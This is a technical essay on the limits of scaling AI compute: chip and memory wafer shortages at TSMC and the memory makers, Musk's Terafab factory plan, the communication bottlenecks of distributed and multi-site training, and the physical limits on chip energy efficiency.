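The two 90% figures measure different things. For CoWoS, Epoch AI compared use with the capacity of the packaging lines, so a share above 90% means the lines were nearly full. For HBM, it compared use with total sales, and AI companies would account for most of those even if supply were ample, because few other products use HBM. The evidence for a memory shortage comes more from prices. The 12% share for logic shows that AI companies could still have obtained many more wafers by outbidding phone and laptop makers.

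By 2026 they were using that room. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's because they measure something different.

| | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025 | 2026 and 2027, forecast |
| Total supply | All 3–5 nm wafers worldwide | TSMC's 3 nm wafers |
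| Counted as AI | Accelerators from four designers | Accelerators, plus the processors and network chips that work with them |
| AI's share | About 12% | Just under 60%, then 86% |

In 2025 Nvidia made its accelerators on a version of the 5 nm process, while phones and PCs took most of the 3 nm wafers. In 2026 Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all moving to 3 nm at once, so AI's share of 3 nm production is rising much faster than its share of all advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 TSMC was producing 3 nm wafers at a rate of 400,000 a quarter. If AI takes just under 60% of a year's output at that rate, it uses about 950,000 wafers, or roughly 22% of all the 3–5 nm wafers the world was then making. AI chips still made on the 5 nm process would add to that, including Nvidia's Blackwell, which will outsell its 3 nm successor Rubin this year. AI's use of advanced wafers has clearly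 risen, but by much less than a jump from 12% to 60% would suggest.

TSMC agrees that chip supply is limiting the industry's growth. On an earnings call in January 2026, chief executive C.C. Wei said he had asked the cloud companies that use his customers' chips whether they would have enough electricity. They told him they had begun planning their power supply five or six years earlier, and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck." Wei said he had also looked into turbines, server racks and cooling systems and found no problem so far. TSMC has an interest in telling investors that demand is secure, but it would also lose the most if it built factories for data centers that never opened. In October it said demand still exceeded supply and that 2027 would be tighter than 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). It had sent a team to the United States to check on power and construction.

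Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC's 3 nm lines to run above 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly because TSMC is moving some production steps to other factories. If phone makers gave up a quarter of their 3 nm wafers, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, provided it also had enough memory and packaging.

Packaging has become less of a problem. TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025, and industry analysts expect roughly 100,000 by the end of 2026. Other companies can take on some of the packaging, and TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it can't produce. Demand for CoWoS remained strong in October, but TSMC promised its customers enough capacity.

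### The memory shortage

Memory supply has not eased in the same way. Nishball and colleagues project that AI will use about 70% of all DRAM wafer capacity by 2027, up from 12% in 2023. DRAM makers are adding wafer capacity, but HBM absorbs most of the increase, which leaves less for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. AI servers also need more ordinary DRAM than before. Each main processor in Nvidia's next generation of racks comes with 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as in the current generation.

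Falling sales of consumer electronics would add only a little to the supply of HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% drop in consumer sales would free up memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of this year's HBM demand. But HBM needs three times the wafer area per bit, so the freed wafers could meet only about a quarter of that demand, and less with HBM4. They expect sales to drop by only 10–15%, and think the memory makers have already planned for it.

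Higher prices for ordinary memory make the problem worse. HBM used to be much more profitable than standard DRAM, so manufacturers readily switched production lines to it. By March 2026, the shortage had pushed profit margins on standard DRAM close to or above those on HBM, so AI companies that want more HBM in 2027 will probably have to pay more than their current contracts specify. Nvidia is also asking for HBM4 that transfers about 11 gigabits per second on each connection, a speed manufacturers struggle to reach without discarding many chips.

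ASML's latest figures suggest that memory makers are now investing heavily. It expects its sales of memory equipment to rise by about 75% in 2026, and memory makers accounted for 46% of its equipment revenue in the third quarter. New factories will take longer. Micron planned to begin building a $9.6 billion HBM plant in Hiroshima in May 2026 and to ship from it around 2028, according to NDTV Profit's *Micron To Invest $9.6 Billion In Western Japan Plant*. SK Hynix reportedly aims to increase its DRAM capacity from about 550,000 wafers a month to 1 million by 2030.

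### Why new factories take years

A chipmaker adds capacity in three steps, which have to happen largely in order. It first builds a cleanroom, a hall where the air is filtered to keep dust from ruining the circuits. It then installs and connects the machines. Finally, in process qualification, engineers run test wafers and adjust the machines until enough of the chips work. Chiam and colleagues say a shortage of cleanroom space prevents TSMC from starting more 3 nm wafers, and memory makers face the same limit.

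Wei says a factory takes two to three years to build, so TSMC's investment in 2026 will add almost nothing to this year's supply and only a little to next year's. Any shortage today results from investment decisions made several years ago. TSMC invested heavily in 2021, then cut its spending slightly in 2023 and again in 2024, just as demand for AI chips took off. It increased spending by 37% to $41 billion in 2025 and planned $52–56 billion for 2026. By October the 2026 plan stood at $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

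TSMC was cautious for much the same reason as the transformer makers. A chip factory incurs nearly all its costs before it sells anything, so an idle factory costs almost as much as a busy one. Wei admitted that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and said a mistake on this scale would be a disaster for TSMC. Stratechery argues that TSMC passes this risk on to the cloud companies, which lose revenue whenever they can't get enough chips. On this view, TSMC will build faster only if it fears losing customers to Samsung or Intel, but moving a chip design to another manufacturer's process takes years and may result in a worse chip.

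There are some signs of that competition. Samsung has won orders for two of Tesla's chips, although TSMC will make them too. TSMC has since increased its budget, and Wei said in October that he had no intention of leaving business for others. The budget increase fits Stratechery's argument, but rising demand alone could explain it just as well.

A chipmaker with money and a finished cleanroom still has to wait for machines. At its third-quarter pace, ASML would sell about 68 EUV machines a year worldwide. It had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). If both increases apply to EUV machines, output would reach about 115 a year. ASML still expects orders to exceed what it can make in both years, and some customers already want to reserve machines for 2030.

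Nobody in a position to know expects much relief before 2028. TSMC has several factories on the way, listed in UDN's *整理包* (2026):

- Its 2 nm capacity should more than double in 2027.
- A second Arizona factory should start mass production in the third quarter of 2027.
- An additional 3 nm factory in Tainan, Taiwan, should follow in the first half of 2028.
- A second factory in Japan should start making 3 nm chips later that year or earlier, as TSMC has given only the year 2028.

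Wei hopes these investments will narrow the gap in 2028 and 2029, but ASML's largest customers expect demand for their chips to exceed supply through at least 2028. Nishball and colleagues think the real change is more likely to come in 2032–2034, when TSMC's factories in Arizona and Japan are fully running and memory makers have built dedicated HBM lines. Their scenario has demand for hundreds of gigawatts of new AI chips a year, which would be much harder to meet than TSMC's present backlog.

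### How many wafers a gigawatt needs

Nishball and colleagues estimate that one gigawatt of compute takes 354,000 wafer starts (discs entering production), counting logic, memory and packaging. Memory accounts for more than 60% of these, or more than 212,000.

For comparison, TSMC starts about 17 million wafers a year across all its processes, including old ones that are no use for AI. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest DRAM makers, can together process around 14.7 million wafers a year, based on estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*.

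| New compute per year | All wafers | Compared with TSMC's total output | Memory wafers, at 60% | Compared with Samsung's and SK Hynix's DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | 3.5 million | 21% | 2.1 million | 14% |
| 100 GW | 35 million | 2.1 times | 21 million | 1.4 times |
| 1 TW | 354 million | 21 times | 212 million | 14 times |

Logic and packaging for 100 GW of AI computing would need up to 14 million wafers, not counting memory, which TSMC doesn't make. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that TSMC sold about 3.4 million 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025.

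So the industry could comfortably make 10 GW of AI chips a year. An article on the enthusiast site Teslarati, *Space finally faced the people living next to its next Terafab mega-project*, puts current world output at roughly 20 GW a year, which would take about 7 million wafers. Reaching 100 GW would take more memory wafers than the two largest memory makers now produce for all purposes. Nishball and colleagues calculate that at around 800 GW, AI would need every EUV machine in the world, leaving none for phones or PCs.

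These ratios will change. Future chips may do more calculation per wafer, but if each chip draws less power, it will take more wafers to use a gigawatt. The 354,000 figure also reflects the current mix of chips, and a design with less memory would need fewer wafers.

The wafers for one gigawatt of AI computing cost about $3 billion, while the finished hardware costs about $33 billion. If wafer prices doubled, the hardware would cost only about 9% more. Buyers could easily afford the increase, but they would still have to wait for new factories.

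### Terafab

Elon Musk plans to build his own factory in response to the shortage. On March 21, 2026, he announced Terafab, a joint project of Tesla, SpaceX and his AI company xAI that would produce 1 TW of AI compute a year. It would make, package and test logic and memory chips at a single site. The original budget was $20–25 billion, and production would start at 100,000 wafers a month and rise to 1 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Game-Changing Facts About Elon Musk's Terafab AI Chip Megafactory in 2026* (2026). About 80% of the compute would go into orbit. The first wafers were due in 2027 and mass production in 2028.

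A factory making a million wafers a month would produce about 70% as much as TSMC. At 354,000 wafers per gigawatt, its annual output of 12 million wafers would provide enough chips for 34 GW, a little over 3% of the stated target. The starting rate of 100,000 wafers a month would provide enough for 3.4 GW a year.

Musk's companies may well use smaller, specialized chips in orbit. But even if those chips needed no memory and Terafab used every wafer for logic and packaging, it would produce only about 85 GW a year, at up to 142,000 wafers per gigawatt. Nishball and colleagues consider whether "1 terawatt" could mean the total installed over 15 to 20 years, and say that target would be barely reachable. By their own wafer figure it falls short, since 34 GW a year for 20 years gives 680 GW. They suspect that the name is mostly branding, like the "giga" in Tesla's Gigafactory.

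The budget has grown since March but is still too small for the goal. In May SpaceX told Grimes County, Texas, that it would invest $55 billion, and perhaps as much as $119 billion, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). The first phase will cost $16.8 billion. In October Musk said spending on equipment would reach tens of billions of dollars by early 2028 and probably exceed $100 billion in the long run, as Mynet's *Elon Musk, Terafab için tarih verdi* (2026) reports. Tesla and SpaceX had not yet decided how to split the cost.

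Terafab's budget of $119 billion looks small for a plant making a million wafers a month, judging by TSMC's spending. TSMC says its capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, which is around 100,000 wafers a month at its present size. It spent $41 billion in 2025. If that sum adds 100,000 wafers a month, a million would cost about $400 billion. The comparison is crude, because TSMC's budget also pays for packaging lines and better processes, and most of Terafab's wafers would be memory.

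Intel joined the Terafab project in April, and SpaceX broke ground that month on a research factory in Austin. On August 6, SpaceX and Tesla presented the first phase in Grimes County, where they expect to use Intel's 14A process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. The completed campus would have more than 100 million square feet of floor space and draw more than 10 GW of power, about ten times as much as the computing equipment in the largest AI data center. SpaceX plans to build its own gas plants to supply it. Construction of the first phase began in October, according to NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?* (2026).

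Musk now hopes to have a working test chip in May or June 2027 and to reach volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. The test chip will contain simple memory circuits called SRAM, which manufacturers commonly use to refine a new process. Musk called the dates "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on them, according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. A leading-edge factory in the United States usually takes three years or more from the start of construction, but Terafab would have about two.

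In the fall, Terafab's buyers informally told Japanese equipment makers that they were aiming to reach the full target of a million wafers a month after 2032. About 700,000 would be memory and at least 300,000 logic.

Nishball and colleagues think the lack of manufacturing knowledge is a deeper problem than money. Tesla designs chips but has never mass-produced them. The established companies have spent decades working out the exact sequence of etching, deposition and lithography steps that gives a high share of working chips, and they keep most of it secret. Nishball and colleagues think Terafab's only realistic option is to license a process and run it, as the Japanese startup Rapidus is trying to do. Rapidus has built a factory for 25,000 wafers a month, according to 오 in *머스크 반도체 공장 '테라팹' 본격 시동*. Terafab's target is 40 times as large.

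The agreement with Intel partly answers this objection for logic chips, although the companies haven't explained how they will divide the work. TSMC is also discussing a role, but Wei insists that TSMC must operate any factory it joins, and Musk says his companies will run Terafab themselves. Either one of them would have to change position, or TSMC could end up renting space there.

No such partner has been publicly named for memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron hold thousands of patents on DRAM and HBM, and Nishball and colleagues think a long-term supply contract or a joint investment with one of them is more realistic than developing memory from scratch. Terafab has advertised for engineers to develop its own DRAM and is considering technical help from a Taiwanese company. As of November, it had not disclosed a process technology for the 70% of its wafers that would be memory. If it has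 to buy memory from the existing manufacturers, it will face the same shortage as other buyers.

Equipment makers have nonetheless started to treat Terafab as a real customer, and Nishball and colleagues say that building even a fraction of it would be a meaningful success. Its early progress depends heavily on ASML. When an analyst asked in October whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines, Musk didn't answer directly but thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries. Unofficial sources expect the first machine in mid-2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026). ASML can't meet all its orders in 2027 or 2028, so an early delivery to Texas would probably delay one to TSMC, Samsung or another chipmaker. Until ASML can build more machines, Terafab would mainly increase the share of the world's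 chips that goes to Musk's companies and would have a much smaller effect on the total.

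## Joining chips into one training run

Each chip in a training run can only work on numbers in its own memory, so the chips have to keep sending each other their results. The links between them carry data much more slowly than the chips process it, and as a developer adds chips to the run, each one spends more of its time waiting.

Even a single chip can sit idle if data arrives too slowly. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to load one byte from its memory, according to *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). It stays busy only if it uses each number many times, which in practice means multiplying tables of at least 900 by 900 numbers. When a developer divides the same job among more chips, each chip gets smaller tables and spends a larger share of its time loading them.

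### Dividing up a training step

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, often millions of tokens, and the training software computes a correction, called a gradient, for every parameter. With data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The groups wait until all of them have finished, then add their gradients together and make the same update to every copy before the next step begins.

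For each parameter, a copy has to receive the other copies' corrections and then the final total. An efficient exchange needs about two numbers per parameter, however many copies there are:

*data exchanged per step, for each copy ≈ 2 × parameters × bytes per parameter*

With two bytes per parameter, each copy of Llama 3.1 405B exchanges 1.6 terabytes per training step. Doubling the number of copies leaves this figure almost unchanged but halves each copy's share of the batch. The calculation takes half as long while the exchange takes the same time, so communication eventually takes longer than calculation.

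A large model also has to be split across chips because it doesn't fit on one. Llama's parameters alone take 810 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of an H100. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each multiplication within a layer and combine their partial results before continuing, which requires the fastest links. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, the chips exchange data four times per layer, or 400 times in a 100-layer model, for every portion of the batch, while data parallelism needs only one exchange of gradients per step. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism among chips in the same server or rack.

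Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a different set of layers, like stations on an assembly line. The groups exchange only the results at the boundaries between their sets of layers, so this method needs much less bandwidth. However, chips can sit idle while they wait for work. If a batch goes through eight stages in one piece, only one stage works at a time. Cutting the batch into 64 pieces reduces the idle time to about 10%, and newer schedules can nearly eliminate it, but smaller pieces use each chip's memory less efficiently.

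### The latency limit

More chips can shorten a step, but they can't carry out two steps at once, because each step starts from the parameters that the last one produced. The only way to need fewer steps is to use bigger batches, and these stop helping beyond a certain size. A batch is a sample of the training data, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the best correction. Once the estimate is good enough, more data barely improves it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

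*improvement per step = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)*

At the critical batch size, a training step achieves half the largest possible improvement. A batch ten times bigger achieves 91% of that maximum, so the developer uses ten times the computation per step for less than twice the progress.

Each step also takes a minimum amount of time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a floor of about 4.5 microseconds for one matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100, the chip before the H100, however small the matrices. They doubled this to 9 microseconds to allow for delays in the network. Each layer needs two multiplications as data moves forward through the model and two more as corrections move back. For a 100-layer model and a three-month run, the limit works out as follows:

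| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible step | 4 × 100 layers × 9 microseconds | 3.6 milliseconds |
| Most steps in three months | 7.9 million seconds ÷ 3.6 milliseconds | 2.2 billion |
| Most training data | 2.2 billion steps × 4 million tokens | 8.8 quadrillion tokens |
| Largest run | 0.3 × tokens² | About 2e31 FLOP |

The last line uses the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. Under these assumptions, no number of chips could complete a larger run in three months.

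### Where efficiency starts to fall

Chips begin to sit idle long before a run reaches this ceiling. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated H100s in groups of eight, linked by Nvidia's NVLink within each group and by slower InfiniBand between groups. They assumed that no chip ever fails and that the critical batch size grows only with the sixth root of training compute. For each size of run, their program searched for the fastest way to divide the work.

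They set the limit of efficient training at the point where chips fall below 80% of the speed that one GPU can sustain alone. For dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, that happens at about 2e28 FLOP. For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, it happens at about 7e28. They also tested better hardware:

| Hardware | Largest efficient run, dense model |
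|---|---|
| H100s with standard links | 2e28 FLOP |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1e29 FLOP |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4e29 FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5e31 FLOP |

The run of 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI projected for 2030 is ten times the first of these limits, but that wouldn't make it impossible. When bandwidth limits a run, ten times as many chips still make it about five times faster. Training for longer also helps, because the limits rise with the square of the run's duration in the simplified version of the model. A nine-month run could therefore be nine times as large as a three-month one, or about 1.8e29 FLOP on H100s with standard links.

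The ceiling depends on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their estimate could be off by a factor of 10 or even 100. Money might run out before a training run reaches the ceiling. They calculated that a run of 1e30 FLOP would have cost more than $1 trillion at 2024 rental prices.

### Bigger batches and faster racks

The calculation above assumed batches of 4 million tokens, which now looks too cautious, because the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of up to 63 million. For a model with 100 layers, batches of that size would raise the three-month ceiling about 250-fold, to roughly 6e33 FLOP.

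Research by Bergsma and colleagues in 2025 suggests that the critical batch size grows with about the square root of the amount of training data. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* extrapolates this to a batch of 1.1 billion tokens for a dataset of 2,000 trillion tokens. That estimate is far less certain than DeepSeek's largest batch of 63 million tokens, because it is 17 times as large.

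Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one rack by NVLink, compared with eight in each simulated H100 group, so developers can spread tensor parallelism over more chips. Developers also now spend more compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Separate groups of chips can generate these attempts with little communication between them.

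Broken hardware may be a more immediate problem than latency. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues at Google (2026) simulated such a cluster in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. With conventional training, it did useful work only 27% of the time. Letting the software drop the broken part and continue with the rest raised the share only to 58%. The researchers deliberately chose a harsh failure rate, but a million-chip run still needs a way to keep going when part of it breaks.

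### Training across several sites

If no single place can supply enough electricity for a training run, a developer can spread the run over several data centers. Data parallelism suits this best because each site can hold a complete copy of the model and exchange only gradients with the others. Epoch AI found in 2024 that distance was not a serious obstacle. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber linking major US data centers. If each training step requires two trips around the loop, a 300-day run has time for up to 240 million steps.

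Bandwidth is the tighter limit. One network switch carrying 51.2 terabits per second would need about five seconds to exchange the gradients of a model with 16 trillion parameters. Developers can solve this by installing more switches and fiber.

The later Epoch AI article works through a 10 GW example, with data centers beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Each plant has 300–800 MW of spare capacity. About 3.7 million GPUs would train a sparse model with 72 trillion parameters for 100 days, using 5e28 FLOP. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run would take 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.

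By the formula above, each site receives 288 terabytes of gradients per step, half from each neighbor. At 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, the exchange takes about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips did nothing else during that time, the run would take only 5% longer. The fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

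The example depends heavily on the batch size. With batches of 63 million tokens, the same run would need 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each. An exchange of 0.22 seconds would then add about 80% to the training time, unless the chips could keep calculating while the data traveled. Faster links would shorten the exchange, but the signal's travel time alone would still add about 9%. Epoch AI also assumes that each site already runs well on its own, at 30% of peak speed, so its 5% covers only the extra delay between sites.

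Splitting a training run across several sites is hard to combine with flexible grid connections. If a grid operator tells one site to shut down for a few hours, a conventional run stops at every site.

### Exchanging updates less often

Google researchers have developed a family of methods called DiLoCo that lets sites work separately for longer:

1. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps.
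2. It works out how far its parameters have moved and shares only that difference.
3. The software averages the differences and applies the result to the shared model, carrying over some of the previous update to keep progress steady.
4. All the sites continue from the new parameters.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in fragments while training continues, which avoids bursts of traffic. Both versions still make every site wait for the slowest one, but Decoupled DiLoCo does not. Its central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends back the result. A group that breaks down can rejoin later.

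In the simulation with 1.2 million chips, dividing them into eight independent groups raised useful work from 58% to 88%. The method also needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. When Douillard and colleagues added chips for part of a run, training time fell by 38%, compared with 20% for conventional training. The same ability to change the number of chips during a run would let training continue while a grid operator held one site offline.

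Infrequent exchanges might produce a worse model, because the copies diverge between updates. For a model with 5 billion parameters, average scores on text tests were 69.8 with Decoupled DiLoCo and 70.1 with conventional training. After further training, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored lower on a test of general knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) but much higher on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8).

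The largest model in these comparisons had 9 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over links of only 2–5 gigabits per second. That is at least 200 times less bandwidth per parameter than in the 10 GW example. But Llama 3.1 405B is 34 times larger, and Google hasn't shown that the method works as well at that size.

### What companies have built

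Developers have already trained leading models in more than one data center. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* reports that Google did so with its first Gemini Ultra model, and Google later split Gemini 2.5's training across nearby buildings. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5, according to Glenn K. Lockwood's *Multicluster training*. By contrast, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists xAI's Grok 3 as trained at a single location.

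It is less clear how far apart the sites can be. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, thought they would have to be fairly close together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed*. Nvidia has since trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart. Nvidia says the run kept more than 96% of its normal speed, AIgazine's *Decentralized AI Training* reports. Nvidia sells the equipment for such networks, and two sites are much easier to coordinate than 23, but the small loss is in line with Epoch AI's estimate.

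Microsoft has gone furthest in building the links. It says the network joining its AI data centers can carry up to 400 terabits per second. A single run that could use all of that capacity on every link would exchange the gradients of a 16-trillion-parameter model in about 0.6 seconds. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that Microsoft has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion. That is far more than the $410 million in Epoch AI's example, although the deals may cover much more than training. *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google was still researching how to use idle chips across its worldwide network.

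Volunteers can also pool their computers over the public internet, as they did to train the model INTELLECT-1. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, so one conventional exchange of Llama 3.1 405B's gradients would take two and a half days. Methods like DiLoCo make such projects possible. The projects' compute is growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* concludes that they are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade.

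Large companies will probably keep building single campuses as long as they can find the power. A network of sites needs permits in several states, has more parts that can fail and requires more complicated software. It also commits the developer to training methods that need little communication, which would be a disadvantage if a better method needed more. Microsoft's Fairwater campus should be big enough for the largest runs EPRI forecasts for 2028, so power alone won't force developers to spread a run across distant sites until near the end of the decade.

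## Limits set by chip efficiency and the Earth's heat balance

More power plants, factories and fiber would ease the shortages described so far, but they would not change how much computation a chip can do with a joule of energy, or how much heat the Earth can take before it warms noticeably.

### Calculation per joule today

A watt is one joule per second, so dividing a chip's speed in FLOP/s by its power in watts gives its efficiency in FLOP per joule. An H100 draws 700 watts. Nvidia's Rubin draws up to 2,300, according to Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, another SemiAnalysis article. With the speeds that Nvidia publishes, the two chips compare as follows:

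| Precision | H100 (2022), FLOP per joule | Rubin (2026), FLOP per joule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4e12 | 1.7e12 | 1.2x |
| 8-bit | 2.8e12 | 7.6e12 | 2.7x |
| 4-bit | – | 1.5e13 | – |

The gain at 8 bits is about 28% a year. At 16 bits there has been almost none, because Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's matrix units only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. Rubin's 16-bit speed is 1.6 times Blackwell's, but its maximum power has risen by at least as much. Customers can get somewhat more calculation per watt by running Rubin at 1,800 watts, and several large customers ran earlier GPUs below full power for this reason.

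The usual figure for annual improvement in the energy efficiency of AI chips is 40%, from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats this figure but also says that efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, which is 29% a year. Its example, a threefold gain between Nvidia's A100 of 2020 and its B200 of 2024, works out to 32% a year. About 30% therefore looks like the better estimate for recent chips, and even that may be hard to sustain, because developers have already gone from 32-bit numbers to 8 or 4 bits, which leaves little or no room to shrink them further.

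Demand for AI computing is growing much faster than chip efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency improves by 30–40% a year, the electrical power those new chips need still grows 1.8- to 1.9-fold a year.

A whole data center does less calculation per joule than its chips alone. By Nvidia's specifications, a 100 MW site holds 40,000 Rubin chips, which allows 2,500 watts for each chip and its supporting equipment. If the chips run at full power, they leave very little for that equipment, but Epoch AI finds that GPUs use only about 40% of the electricity in AI data centers.

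### Where the energy goes

Nearly all modern chips use a design called CMOS, in which transistors switch on and off by gaining or losing electric charge. Each switch charges or discharges the transistor and the wire attached to it, and today's circuits lose almost all of that energy as heat. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected typical costs, given here in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule:

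| Operation | Energy in picojoules |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.0001–0.1 |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 0.15 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | 5 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1–10 |

Reading a 16-bit number from DRAM therefore takes 80 picojoules, as much energy as 530 arithmetic operations. If a chip used each number only once, nearly all its energy would go to reading memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a higher figure of 20–40 picojoules per bit, but for manufacturing processes of the 45 nm class, many generations older than the 3 nm process used for Rubin.

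Keeping data close to the arithmetic units saves a great deal of energy. *TokenJoule* (2026) reports that on modern GPUs, reading from DRAM takes about three times as much energy as reading from the cache that the whole chip shares, and eight times as much as reading from the small memory inside each core. An operation also takes about 18 times as much energy in a general-purpose vector unit as in a matrix unit, which is one reason accelerators devote so much of their circuitry to matrix multiplication.

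Shrinking transistors has reduced the energy used by the wires less than the energy used by the transistors themselves. A centimeter of wire on a chip stores about as much charge at a given voltage as it did 15 years ago, and a modern chip contains kilometers of wire. In 2004, wires already accounted for about half of the energy used in switching, and Ho and colleagues think they now account for most of it.

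### Landauer's minimum

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. A bit can be in either of two states, 0 or 1. Erasing it means forcing it into one known state, whatever it held before, which halves the number of possible states. The bit's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, falls by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin). Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least that much. At temperature *T*, this requires heat:

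*minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2*

At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, this comes to 1.38e-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87e-21 joules. According to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), the best logic gates typically use 100,000 times this minimum. The most efficient gates in the table above use about 35,000 times the minimum.

Practical chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum for several reasons. Heat makes electrons move at random, and a bit held by a barrier of only *kT* ln 2 would flip constantly. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times more energy. Computing faster also takes more energy. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that a computer could reach Landauer's minimum only if it stayed in equilibrium throughout, so any calculation that finishes in a finite time must use more. Finally, a single multiplication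 needs dozens or hundreds of switches, each with a wire to charge.

Cooling the chip doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. A colder chip releases less heat per erased bit, but a refrigerator has to pump that heat back up to room temperature. For a chip at 0.015 kelvin, even a perfect refrigerator would use about 20,000 joules for every joule it removed. That work exactly cancels the energy saved by cooling, so the total is still at least *kT* ln 2, where *T* is room temperature.

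### How much improvement is left

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient conventional chips could become before they reach physical limits. They considered arithmetic on 4-bit numbers and split the energy of each operation into two parts:

*energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)*

They also examined leakage, the current that escapes through transistors that are switched off, and found it small enough to ignore. For every other quantity they set a range, from the most optimistic value they found plausible to a cautious one:

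| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3e-20 to 1e-18 joules |
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance of the wires | One-tenth of today's value to today's value |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lower figure of 30 switches comes from a very simple 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch at any one time. The higher figure includes control circuits and other overhead. In the middle of the ranges, transistors and wires each use about 5e-17 joules per operation, so a breakthrough in only one would at most double efficiency.

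A computer program then drew random values from these ranges many times. The resulting estimates center on 4.7e15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. To compare this with the H100, which has no 4-bit mode, Ho and colleagues assumed that a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. On that basis, they concluded that progress had a 50% chance of stopping after a further 207-fold improvement.

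Rubin's 4-bit efficiency would have to improve about 310-fold to reach the central estimate, and its 16-bit efficiency about 170-fold. If efficiency improves 30–40% a year, these gains would take 15 to 22 years. A fivefold error would move the date by about five or six years.

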